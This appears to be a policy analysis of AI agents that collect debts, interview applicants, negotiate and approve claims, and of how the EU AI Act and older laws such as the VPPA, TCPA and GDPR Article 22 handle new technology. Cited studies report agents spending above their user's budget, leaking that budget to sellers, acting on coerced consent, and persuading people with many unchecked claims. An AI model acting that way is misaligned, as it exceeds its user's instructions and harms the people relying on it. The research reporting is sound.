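| One year | 0.7 points | 5 points |

The shortfall is the difference in money collected compared with human callers, in percentage points of the overdue amount. Four days of AI calls left a small gap that a year of human calls did not close. Borrowers the AI had called first were also one to two percentage points more likely to miss each of their next twelve payments. Human calls made at a weekend or by a junior caller were also less effective at first, but they left no lasting gap. Choi and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, because even the junior callers did much better than the AI.

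On the first call a borrower answered, the AI was 21 percentage points less likely to obtain a promise to pay, and borrowers were less likely to keep the promises they made to it. The lender assigned these cases at random, so the difference came from the conversations and not from borrowers' credit scores.

The AI collected less for the lender than human callers did, but this does not mean that borrowers were worse off, because Choi and colleagues measured repayments, not hardship. Some of the human advantage came from calling borrowers' families and colleagues, which human callers did more often than the AI until April 2022. Once the lender barred both human callers and the AI from doing so before the fifth day, the AI's shortfall up to the fourth day dropped from 13.3 to 9.4 points. The AI put pressure on people with small debts by calling them almost twice a day for up to a year. Borrowers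 who still did not pay incurred late fees and risked a bad credit record after 90 days, while some who did pay may have borrowed from relatives, as the script suggested.

Newer collectors run on language models, and laboratory tests indicate a different weakness. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) found that the models conceded too much compared with human negotiators, and added modules that plan the negotiation and judge proposed decisions to correct this. *Everyone is unique* (2026) introduces a benchmark with debtors of varied personalities, on which most existing models succeeded less than 75% of the time. It also trains a model to recover more money over the long term while keeping the debtor's experience acceptable. Both papers treat an agent's generosity as something developers can adjust. A borrower may therefore get six months to pay instead of twelve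 because of a training decision, even if the agent has assessed nothing about her.

People's stated reactions to AI debt collectors are less negative than the Chinese repayment data suggest. Goetze, Clajus and Stricker (2026), in *AI in Debt Collection*, compared responses to human and AI collectors among 3,514 people in eleven European countries. Help Net Security's *Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors* reports that participants felt less judged by the AI. However, each had only read a script describing a call. Feeling less judged might be why the Chinese borrowers found it easier to break a promise to a machine.

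Whether an agent discloses that it is an AI may also affect its results. Choi and colleagues cite a 2019 trial by Luo and colleagues in which AI callers offering loan renewals did as well as proficient human sellers, but their success rate fell by 80% when they identified themselves as AI at the start of the call. The Philippine AI interviewer identified itself in every call and still did well. Job applicants have a reason to continue the call that people receiving a sales call lack.

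### When one side has the weaker agent

A borrower or shopper could also use her own agent. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated this with nine language models that bargained over real products, including cars, electronics and houses. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its user's budget, and the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost. They tested 50 products at five budget levels, with up to 30 rounds of offers.

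They then compared deals between two copies of a strong model with deals in which one side used a weaker model. Buyers with a weaker agent paid about 1% to 2% more, and sellers with a weaker agent earned about 7% to 14% less. Some agents also broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest of the nine, bought above its user's budget at a rate of 11.8%. Others revealed the budget when the seller asked, and the seller then raised its offers towards that figure, sometimes above the list price. Agents with generous budgets bargained less hard, so a wealthier user could pay more for the same item.

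Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment with real goods. The company recruited 69 of its employees, gave each a $100 budget and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to sell or buy. Their agents then traded without consulting them. In the market whose results counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

The researchers ran three more markets in parallel. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of getting the weaker model Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

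Participants did not notice the difference between the models, and gave deals made by either one an average fairness score of about 4, the midpoint of a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on prices. The sums were small, and the participants were colleagues who had volunteered. Nobody lost money to a stronger model, because everyone had Opus in the one market where people exchanged their goods.

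A more capable model does not always earn its user more. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares GPT-5.2 with the older and weaker GPT-4o-mini as buyers in supply-chain bargaining. In deals where neither side accepted a loss, GPT-4o-mini earned $3,349 per deal and GPT-5.2 earned $2,059. GPT-4o-mini also failed to close 15.4% of its negotiations and made some irrational deals, but its expected profit was still $2,782 after accounting for both. The paper concludes that greater capability led to more balanced deals, though a buyer would want deals in its own favor.

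So the choice of model affects the terms users get, but whether it helps or hurts them depends on the setting and is hard for them to predict. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) found that users in its simulated markets lost value because their agents made mistakes, not because the agents had interests of their own. It recommends keeping people involved in high-stakes transactions. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies for inequality between agents, a basic agent service for everyone and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. It leaves open whether this inequality is worse than existing inequalities, and suggests that agents could weaken online platforms' power over their users.

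### How far conversation alone can move people

The Chinese callers were bad at persuasion, but current models are not. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated it again. In the first two experiments, people who talked to an AI moved about 14 points more on average than people who had chatted about something neutral. The AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid preparation.

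In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased donations by 21.3 pence per person, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for years.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When restricted to human length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Persuasion correlated more closely with the number of factual claims than with the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell who was giving them false information.

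This helps explain why the two bodies of evidence conflict. An agent on the phone can't deliver 294 words in a second, so it loses much of a text agent's advantage. The Chinese caller also worked from a script, and asked for much more than a change of opinion or part of a £1 bonus. A lender using a current model to negotiate by chat would probably do better than the one in China, but nobody has shown by how much.

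When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on donations. That is reassuring for political opinions, but less so for negotiations, where the effect has to last only until the other person accepts. A borrower who agrees to a repayment plan still owes the instalments after the argument stops convincing her.

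### Agents that put decisions into effect

An agent can also misread a person and act on the mistake. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested four production voice systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in the laboratory, on calls in which the caller's tone contradicted the words. All four acted on the words, approving wire transfers that callers had authorised in frightened voices, enrolling callers whose agreement was plainly sarcastic, and ending calls with people who were crying but insisted that nothing was wrong. A bank employee might well have stopped the transfer and asked whether someone else was in the room.

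A pilot that began in Utah on 5 October allows an AI system from Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatment to patients without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). The state already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. Those renewals continue treatment that a clinician chose, whereas Nolla's system starts the treatment.

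The pilot limits harm mainly by letting the system choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician also approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

Checks of this kind work best against frequent errors. If the system made a serious mistake with one patient in 500, there would be a 37% chance that none of the first 500 patients was affected. After those 500, a physician would find such a case only if it fell into the weekly sample. Prior approval also keeps the wrong cream from reaching the patient, who may already have used it by the time of a later review.

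An insurer or benefits office could copy the staged approach for claims, starting with a short list of simple claims and full human approval. Limiting the damage would be harder, because wrongly refusing payment for an operation is more serious than choosing the wrong cream. A reviewer who works from the agent's file can spot a refusal that doesn't match the documents, but probably won't notice that the agent never asked for a letter that would have proved the claim.

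### Harms with and without a score

Organisations selected people unequally and wrongly refused applications before they had AI, and an auditor can look for these harms in the outcomes. The other harms in the table can occur even when nobody has been ranked or classified.

| Harm | How it reaches the person | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal selection of candidates | Score | Audit of a real system with about 497,000 records |
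| Wrong approval or refusal | Act | Familiar from human decisions; the physicians' checks in Utah address it |
| Poor choice of questions | Conversation | Transcripts show that questioning varies, but the agent did better than human recruiters on average |
| Too few concessions, or too many | Conversation | Laboratory tests of debt negotiators |
| Pressure to pay or agree | Conversation | Field data from one lender and large persuasion experiments |
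| Unequal terms because of the model | Conversation and act | Simulations and one trial among volunteers, with a clear counterexample |
| Acting on consent that was not genuine | Act | One laboratory test of four voice systems |

Among the harms an agent can cause without scoring anyone, pressure has the strongest evidence, because two large sets of experiments show that the way a system talks changes what people do. The evidence on unequal terms is weaker but worrying, since participants in Anthropic's experiment could not tell that they had done badly. On poor interview questions, the best trial so far favours the agent, which is a reason not to assume that unscored interviews are dangerous, though it does not help an applicant whose call failed.

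### Limits of laboratory bargaining and single-firm trials

Laboratory bargaining leaves out most of what restrains a real negotiator. The agents face no regulator or risk to their reputation, and usually no human customer who might end the call. Their prompts are short, whereas a company would spend months tuning an agent that handled its debts. The models also become outdated quickly. GPT-3.5, one of the weak models in the simulations by Zhu and colleagues, is several generations old, so the size of the gaps they measured is a poor guide to the gaps between agents on sale today.

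Trials at a single firm have real consequences, but what researchers can learn depends on the firm. In the Philippines, recruiters applied a quality threshold and had a steady supply of vacancies, so an extra offer to one applicant did not take a job from another. When an employer has only one vacancy, an agent that draws out better answers from some applicants than from others changes who gets the job but not the average offer rate. The applicants also sought entry-level customer service work, for which a fifteen-minute call may be enough. An agent that interviews surgeons or head teachers might miss much more.

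A trial at a single firm also can't show what happens when many firms use the same agent. If a widely used agent handles an applicant's accent badly, the applicant may have the same bad interview with every employer that uses it, whereas someone misunderstood by one human interviewer can try another employer. Similarly, Choi and colleagues could track borrowers' payments to one lender, but not whether borrowers fell behind with other lenders to make those payments.

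None of these experiments compared an agent that met the EU's high-risk requirements with one that did not. They can help show which activities cause harm, but they don't estimate how much of that harm the EU would prevent by listing an activity as high-risk.

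## How older laws fared when the technology changed

No court has applied the AI Act's list to an agent, but courts have often applied older statutes to technology that the drafters never saw. American judges have applied a 1988 law about video rentals to websites that stream sports clips. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union applied a rule on automated decisions, dating from 1995, to a credit score. Such cases offer some evidence on whether neutral wording helps a law outlast the technology its drafters had in mind, a question legal scholars have argued about for twenty years.

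### What neutral wording promises

EU legislators made technology neutrality a principle of telecommunications law in 2002, so that a company's duties would not depend on which kind of network it ran. The principle soon became a slogan for digital policy in general. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, examined the principle in relation to electronic signatures, the constitutional secrecy of communications and the misuse of devices in cybercrime. Koops concluded that legislation should be general enough to outlast particular technologies, but specific enough that people can tell what it requires of them. The right balance depends on how fast the technology is changing and how urgently people need certainty, among other things. Koops suggests mixing abstract and concrete rules and evaluating them periodically.

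The AI Act roughly follows that approach. It combines an abstract definition of an AI system with a concrete list of uses, which the European Commission must review every year. Nannini and colleagues explain that legislators chose a functional definition so they would not have to update it whenever AI architectures changed.

Technology-neutral wording can also make a law harder to evade. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) cites the EU's legislation on genetically modified organisms as a case where technology-specific rules gave companies a reason to develop what the legal scholar Dan Burk calls "perverse innovations". Such innovations comply with the text of a rule but defeat its purpose.

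*Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (Reed, 2007) found that advocates of technology neutrality used the term in several different senses, and asked whether neutrality achieves what legislators want. The term's meaning also varies in the debate about the AI Act. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) extends the principle from techniques to the way companies divide up the work, arguing that a neutral law should not favour one arrangement of model makers, system builders and deployers over another. It also argues that agents fit neither the high-risk category nor the category of general-purpose models neatly, and that much of the risk from agents depends on how companies deploy them. Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported the project, although the paper states that the views are the authors' own.

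### Why critics distrust it

Paul Ohm argued in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010) that a technology-neutral police surveillance power grows as the technology improves, without anyone voting to extend it. By contrast, he argued, a power that names a technology goes out of date, and Congress then has to decide again how much surveillance it wants.

Both sides of that dispute can find support in the US statute at its centre, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. Its drafters wanted it to accommodate new technology, but according to Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026), parts of it are decades out of date. One provision lets investigators obtain emails without a full search warrant once a provider has stored them for more than 180 days. Although it names no device, the provision made sense only when storage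 was expensive and people rarely left old messages on a server. Cooper (2026), in *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence*, nevertheless recommends more technology-neutral rules.

Brad Greenberg's *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016) contains the most detailed criticism of technology neutrality. It concerns the US Copyright Act of 1976, which protects works in any medium "now known or later developed". Linford summarises and answers Greenberg's criticism in *Improving Technology Neutrality Through Compulsory Licensing* (2016).

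Greenberg starts from the difficulty of predicting how technology will change. A legislator who knows ploughs can imagine a sharper plough but not the combustion engine, and so cannot know whether a rule about ploughs will do good or harm when a court applies it to engines. Even the people most affected by a new technology get this wrong. Film studios opposed Sony's Betamax video recorder, and later earned a significant part of their income from prerecorded cassettes.

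Neutral wording also leaves many cases unclear. Legislators who believe that their law needs no updating may leave companies to litigate those cases for years. Judges' rulings then depend on which features of a technology they consider. Napster, Aimster and Grokster all let people download music without paying the copyright owners, but the courts found different grounds for liability, partly because the services' designs differed. Greenberg's last objection is that neutrality favours established companies, because it extends their existing rights to every new business model.

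Greenberg would instead have Congress list categories of technology and let an agency decide whether a new product is equivalent to one of them. Linford agrees with much of Greenberg's account of the problem but doubts this solution. Linford argues that a list of narrow categories only multiplies puzzles like the one posed by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who asked whether a rule against vehicles in a park keeps out an ambulance. This argument bears directly on Annex III, because each of its 25 use cases has its own boundaries.

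*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) raises similar worries but goes further, arguing against writing any preventive rules for emerging technologies. It proposes letting judges adapt general law case by case instead. The histories below show that this can take a long time.

### Video tapes, streaming and tracking pixels

In 1987 a video shop clerk gave a reporter a list of 146 films that the family of Robert Bork, a nominee to the US Supreme Court, had rented. The reporter published an article about them, and Congress passed the Video Privacy Protection Act a year later. The Act bars a "video tape service provider" from knowingly disclosing which videos an identifiable customer has obtained, unless the customer consents or another exception applies. A customer can sue for at least $2,500 per violation.

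The definition in the U.S. Code's *Wrongful disclosure of video tape rental or sale records* (2011) covers anyone in the business of renting, selling or delivering "prerecorded video cassette tapes or similar audio visual materials". The reference to cassettes looks very specific, but Congress included "similar audio visual materials", which helped the law apply to later technology.

The first ruling on whether the Act covers streaming came in 2012, in a case against Hulu, five years after Netflix began streaming films. Hulu argued that "materials" must be physical and that Congress had been thinking of shops selling goods. The court disagreed, as Mondaq (2012) reported, because the phrase concerns the video content and not how it reaches the customer. According to Hunton's *California Court Denies Hulu's Motion to Dismiss*, the court also concluded from the legislative history that Congress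 wanted the protection to last as technologies evolved. The court therefore applied the Act to streaming 24 years after it passed, without Congress having to amend it.

Congress amended the Act that year to let a customer consent to disclosure once, over the internet, where the old text had required written consent. The privacy group EPIC had asked it to confirm that the Act covers streaming and to give users the right to inspect the information held on them. EPIC's *Video Privacy Protection Act* (2012) describes a bill that would instead let companies such as Netflix obtain blanket consent to disclosure. The amendment did not change the 1988 definition of "personally identifiable information", and most of the later trouble comes from that definition and the definition of "consumer".

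In 1988 a disclosed list went to someone like the reporter, who could read the name at the top. Today a website typically contains a tracking pixel, which is code that sends Facebook or an advertising company a web address and an identification number. WilmerHale's *2025 Year In Review* (2026) reports that appeal courts disagree on whether this identifies anybody. One court asks whether the information is reasonably and foreseeably likely to reveal what the person watched, while three others ask whether an ordinary person could readily work it out. In *Solomon v. Flipps Media* (2025), the pixel allegedly sent a video's title inside a string of characters, together with the user's social media number. The court dismissed the case because an ordinary person would probably not understand either, although the company receiving the data could presumably read both easily.

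The word "similar" in the Video Privacy Protection Act describes the tapes, not the customer's identity, so it could not broaden what counts as identifying a customer. McAllister (2017), in *Modernizing the Video Privacy Protection Act*, contrasts this with the law protecting children's privacy online. Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission power to expand that law's definition of personal information, and the Commission added IP addresses, device identifiers and the customer numbers held in cookies. The Video Privacy Protection Act gave no agency that power, so users had to wait for Congress or the courts.

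Even the successful phrase has limits. Two appeal courts held in 2025 that the Act does not cover cinemas. They reasoned that a cinema sells an experience rather than delivering a tape or something like it, because the audience cannot pause or rewind the film.

The dispute over "consumer" has reached the Supreme Court. The Act protects any "subscriber of goods or services from a video tape service provider". Michael Salazar, who subscribed to an online newsletter from Paramount and watched videos on its sports website, claims that Paramount told Facebook what he had watched. Two appeal courts would protect a subscriber to any of a video provider's goods or services. Two others would protect only subscribers to something audiovisual, and one of these limits protection to the videos that the subscription covers.

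The Court refused to hear two related cases in December 2025, but on 26 January 2026 it agreed to hear *Salazar v. Paramount Global* (2026). At the hearing on 14 October, as Kunzelman (2026) reported in *Blockbuster-era law governing privacy of video rentals gets a fresh look*, Justice Elena Kagan called the wording "relatively clear" and told Paramount's lawyer that the company could ask for consent or stop selling the data. Justice Samuel Alito asked why so many lower court judges had rejected a literal reading. Law360's *Justices Appear Wary Of Broad Reach For Video Privacy Law* described several justices as hesitant, while Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory*, expected the customers to win. The Court has not yet ruled on the definition, which Congress wrote 38 years ago.

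### Autodialers and artificial voices

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 forbids callers from using an "automatic telephone dialing system" or "an artificial or prerecorded voice" to call mobile phones without the recipient's consent. The two phrases appear in the same sentence of the Act but fared very differently as the technology changed.

In the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, Congress defined an autodialer by its mechanism, as equipment that can store or produce telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and dial them. At the time, telemarketers used such machines to call numbers at random, which sometimes tied up hospital lines or all of a business's lines. Companies later moved to software that dials from lists of customers, which annoys people in much the same way but doesn't generate any numbers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which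 administers the Act, began treating some of that software as an autodialer in 2003.

The Supreme Court settled the definition of an autodialer in *Facebook v. Duguid* in April 2021. Noah Duguid, who had no Facebook account, had received text messages about logins to one. The Court held that equipment is an autodialer only if it can use a random or sequential number generator to store or produce the numbers. On Duguid's broader reading, an ordinary smartphone could have been an autodialer, since it also stores and dials numbers. The Court acknowledged the argument that its reading left people exposed to newer machines, but answered that only Congress could change the definition. After thirty years, the definition covered little of the equipment that companies were using.

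The words "artificial voice" covered new technology better. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. Within three weeks, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" within the meaning of the Act. It did not need new legislation, because the phrase describes what the person hears, not how the caller produces it.

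That ruling also covers an agent that uses a synthetic voice to phone borrowers in arrears or interview applicants. Its practical effect is modest, because the caller needs consent, which people may well have given along with their phone number, and the Act does not regulate how an agent bargains or which questions it asks. The FCC's reading has also become less secure since the Supreme Court decided in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (June 2025) that district courts hearing cases under the Act are not bound by the FCC's interpretation. A court would probably still find that an AI voice counts as artificial under the Act.

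### A recorded interview in Illinois

Illinois wrote its Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act for one product, software that employers were using around 2019 to analyse recordings of job applicants answering set questions. The Act, in force since January 2020, applies to employers that ask applicants to record video interviews and use AI to analyse the submitted videos. The employer must notify each applicant, explain how the AI works and which general characteristics it evaluates, and obtain consent. It must also delete the video if the applicant asks.

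The voice agent that phones 400 applicants does not meet these conditions, because there is no video and the applicants do not record or submit anything. An avatar that interviews applicants in a live video call comes closer, but the employer could argue that the applicants took part in a conversation and did not submit a video. Perversely, an applicant has more protection when software analyses a one-minute clip than when an agent questions the applicant for fifteen minutes and decides what to ask next.

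Courts seem unlikely to fill this gap by reading the Act broadly, because it specifies no penalty and does not say who may enforce it, so applicants have little reason to sue. The legislature filled the gap by amending the Illinois Human Rights Act. The amendment, signed in August 2024 and in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in recruitment, hiring, promotion and other employment decisions, and requires them to give notice that they use it. It covers the phone agent because it regulates AI by its effect on employment decisions, whatever form the interview takes.

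The broader law took effect six years after the older Act, which is quick by the standards of the American federal statutes. It gives an applicant who talks to the agent general protection against discrimination, but it does not carry over the older Act's duties to explain the system and obtain consent, which still apply only to recorded video.

### How a rule on decisions came to cover scores

The EU's rule on automated decisions goes back to Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive. It gave people a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and is based solely on automated processing of data "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects", such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability and conduct. The rule named no technique. It is now Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

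The 1995 directive covered only automated decisions that involved evaluating the person. Article 22 of the GDPR covers a decision based solely on automated processing, "including profiling", if it has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. Profiling reads most naturally here as one example, so a person who challenges an agent's decision has a good argument that no evaluation is necessary. Most entries in Annex III still depend on verbs like "evaluate".

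For more than two decades the word "solely" weakened the rule. A credit agency could say that it only calculated a score and that the bank made the decision, and the bank could say that one of its employees had looked at the file, which left the person refused a loan with no right against either.

The Court of Justice dealt with the first half of this problem in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, decided on 7 December 2023. A bank had refused a customer a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. The customer asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but refused to disclose how it weighted the factors, which it regarded as a trade secret. It also pointed out that its clients made the actual decisions.

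The Court held that SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it calculates the probability that someone will repay, if a third party "draws strongly" on that probability in deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. The German court had found that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that if the rule applied only to the bank, customers could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank often would not have the information to explain the score.

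A later judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), made the right more useful. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court required an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, in a form the customer can understand, so a formula alone would not be enough.

Article 22 of the GDPR may soon become less strict. It allows solely automated decisions where they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the contract exception so that a company could rely on it even if a human could have taken the decision. The proposal is part of a package of changes to data law, separate from the Omnibus that amended the AI Act.

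### Agents and Article 22

The SCHUFA judgment extended the GDPR's rule on automated decisions to the scores behind those decisions. When companies replace scoring systems with agents, the agent takes the decision that the score used to inform, so the rule covers the simplest agents without the judgment. A claims agent that refuses payment and sends the letter makes a solely automated decision on any reading. The GDPR's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application and e-recruiting without human intervention as examples.

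Article 22 of the GDPR fills one of the gaps left by Annex III of the AI Act, which on the European Commission's reading does not cover a private health insurer's agent that rejects claims. Article 22's protection depends on whether the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and refusing to pay for an operation surely does. If the insurer relies on the contract or consent exception, the patient must still be able to obtain human intervention, state a point of view and contest the refusal. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on health data. However, these rights apply only after the decision, and they don't require the insurer to test the agent beforehand, as the AI Act's high-risk rules would.

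The judgment matters more when a company keeps a person in the process. If a recruiter approves the agent's rejections one by one but draws strongly on its ranking, the ranking itself can be the decision under the Court's reasoning. The case concerned a score calculated by a separate agency. The Court did not have to say how much independent thought a human reviewer must show before the decision stops being automated, and lenders and employers have an incentive to test that limit.

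Both laws are hard to apply to an interview that ends in a transcript. If the recruiters read every transcript and decide for themselves, there is neither an automated decision nor a score. The agent's choice of follow-up questions may have affected who got the job, but the applicant would have to persuade a court that choosing a question is a decision with significant effects. A written summary gives the applicant a better case, since recruiters may draw strongly on it as a bank draws on a score.

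Negotiation raises a different problem. Suppose a collection agent offers a borrower six months to pay and refuses to allow twelve. That refusal can count as a decision under the Court's broad concept, and an instalment agreement changes the borrower's legal position. The lender would argue that agreeing to terms is different from being subject to a decision. The SCHUFA judgment does not settle this, because nobody had bargained with the loan applicant in that case.

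### A software vendor as the employer's agent

American anti-discrimination law is older than any of these rules, and its drafters had no technology in mind. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination on grounds such as race, whether an employer rejects applicants by hand, by test or by software. Employees and applicants can challenge both intentional discrimination and neutral practices that disproportionately affect a protected group. Separate statutes cover age and disability.

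Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software, and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers. The statutes plainly prohibited the alleged discrimination, but it was unclear whether they applied to a software vendor that doesn't employ the people it helps screen.

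In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed the main claims in Mobley v. Workday to proceed. The anti-discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent, in the traditional legal sense of someone who acts for another. The court held that Workday could be such an agent if, as Mobley alleged, employers had delegated to it their usual task of rejecting candidates or moving them forward. It distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by its own criteria. It also refused to treat software decision-makers differently from human ones, because doing so could greatly weaken anti-discrimination law.

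In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other rejected applicants aged 40 or over can join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. To prove that it does, applicants will need to get data on outcomes from vendors and employers.

An AI agent that interviews applicants and sends out rejections fits the court's idea of delegation better than a ranking tool does. The vendor of a general-purpose agent has a stronger defence. If an office manager tells the agent to pick the eight best of 60 applications, the vendor can argue that it supplied something closer to the spreadsheet. That comparison is weakened because the agent itself judges who is "best", a point the court in the Mobley case has not had to decide. The employer is liable either way, so someone remains responsible under the neutral statute. Under the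 AI Act, there might be no one responsible if a single instruction does not make a firm the provider.

A change of policy can weaken even a broadly worded rule. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritise enforcement based on disproportionate effects. The statutes did not change and private plaintiffs can still sue, but an applicant is now less likely to get help from the government.

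### Why some phrases lasted

Some technology-specific terms still worked after the technology changed. "Video tape service provider" still covers streaming, while the more abstract "personally identifiable information" in the same Act has divided the courts. What a term describes seems to matter more than how specific it is. The people these laws protect hear an "artificial voice" or watch a video's content, and both stayed recognisable when the equipment changed. A random number generator is inside the caller's machine, so companies could replace it without the people they called noticing.

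By that test, Annex III is mixed. "Recruitment or selection" describes a process that an applicant goes through, whether a person or a machine asks the questions. "Risk assessment and pricing" describes two operations inside an insurance company. An agent can refuse a patient's claim without performing either, and the patient may not know or care about the difference. "Creditworthiness" lies in between, since a borrower sees that the loan was refused but not the judgement about repayment that led to the refusal.

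Catch-all words such as "similar" broaden only the noun they are attached to. The words "in particular" in entry 4(a), for example, bring interviewing into recruitment but do not extend the entry to debt collection or insurance claims.

How well older laws coped also depended heavily on who could adapt their wording and how quickly. The FCC took less than three weeks to apply an existing phrase to AI voices, and the Federal Trade Commission could add new identifiers to the children's privacy rules without asking Congress. The European Commission can similarly add entries to Annex III by delegated act. Where only a court could adapt a law, the delay depended partly on whether anyone had a reason to sue. The Video Privacy Protection Act offers $2,500 per violation and has produced many rulings, some of them contradictory. The Illinois video Act offers applicants no damages, and its scope has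 not grown beyond its text. The AI Act lets people complain to a market surveillance authority but gives them no fixed sum in damages, so court rulings on Annex III may come slowly.

These histories are a small and uneven sample. They probably make old wording look worse than it is, because disputes leave much more of a record than laws that people apply to new technology without argument. The delays also measure different things. Credit scores were already common when the EU adopted its rule in 1995, so the 28 years before the SCHUFA judgment show how long an unclear phrase can go without an authoritative interpretation, even when the technology changes little.

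| Law and phrase | Written for | What came next | Who adapted the rule | Time from law to answer | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Privacy Protection Act (1988), "similar audio visual materials" | Rented video tapes | Streaming | A federal court, in the Hulu case | 24 years | Covers streaming but not cinemas |
| Same Act, "consumer" and "personally identifiable information" | A shop's customer list | Newsletters, tracking pixels | Nobody yet; appeal courts disagree | 38 years and counting | Supreme Court heard the "consumer" dispute in October |
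| Telephone Consumer Protection Act (1991), "random or sequential number generator" | Machines that dial numbers at random | Software that dials from customer lists | The FCC in part; the Supreme Court then narrowed the phrase | 30 years | Misses most list-based dialing |
| Same Act, "artificial or prerecorded voice" | Recorded messages | AI voices | The FCC | 33 years, but under three weeks after the fake Biden calls | Covers AI voices, though courts need not follow the FCC |
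| Illinois video interview Act (2020), "record video interviews" | Filmed answers analysed by software | Live voice interviewers | The state legislature, through a broader law | 6 years | Old Act misses voice agents; the broader law has applied since January |
| EU rule on automated decisions (1995, now GDPR Article 22), "decision" | Fully automated refusals | Scores that lenders follow almost automatically | The Court of Justice, in SCHUFA | 28 years | Covers scores that others draw on strongly; the Commission has proposed looser exceptions |
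| US Civil Rights Act (1964), an employer's "agent" | People and firms that hire for an employer | Screening software sold by vendors | A federal court, in the Workday case | 60 years | A vendor can be liable in principle; the 2024 and 2025 rulings left the question of bias open |

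## How risk lists are amended, and how often

Some of the older laws coped with new technology because an agency could adapt the rules without waiting for the legislature. The AI Act gives the European Commission a similar power over the list of uses in Annex III. The Commission has been able to add, reword and delete entries since August 2024, but so far it has not changed any.

### What the Commission can change by itself

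The Commission amends Annex III by delegated act. It drafts the change, consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. Under Article 97, as the Omnibus reworded it, each of them then has three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. An objection from either stops the act. Parliament and the Council can't rewrite the proposed entry, only accept or reject it as a whole.

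Article 7 sets two conditions for adding or rewording a use case. The systems must be intended for use in one of the eight existing areas, and must pose a risk at least equal to that of the uses already listed. The European Commission says the second condition is comparative and that "technological novelty or public concern" alone cannot satisfy it.

The criteria for this comparison, listed in Article 7(2), include how widely people use the system, what data it processes, what harm it has caused or could cause, how dependent people are on the outcome, and whether other EU law already protects them. The most interesting criterion for agents is how autonomously the system acts and whether a person can override it. Autonomy counts in favour of listing when the Commission decides whether to create an entry, although the amount of human supervision makes no difference when a regulator decides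 whether a product matches an existing one.

It is less clear which listed use a new one has to match. Annex III includes both lie detectors for asylum interviews and software that targets job advertisements, which few people would call equally dangerous. The European Commission could add far more uses if it may compare them with the mildest entry than if they have to match the typical one. It claims "a certain margin of discretion" in applying the criteria, and a court would probably allow it some.

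To delete a use from the list, the Commission must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection under EU law. Industry critics of the list could in theory get entries removed this way without new legislation.

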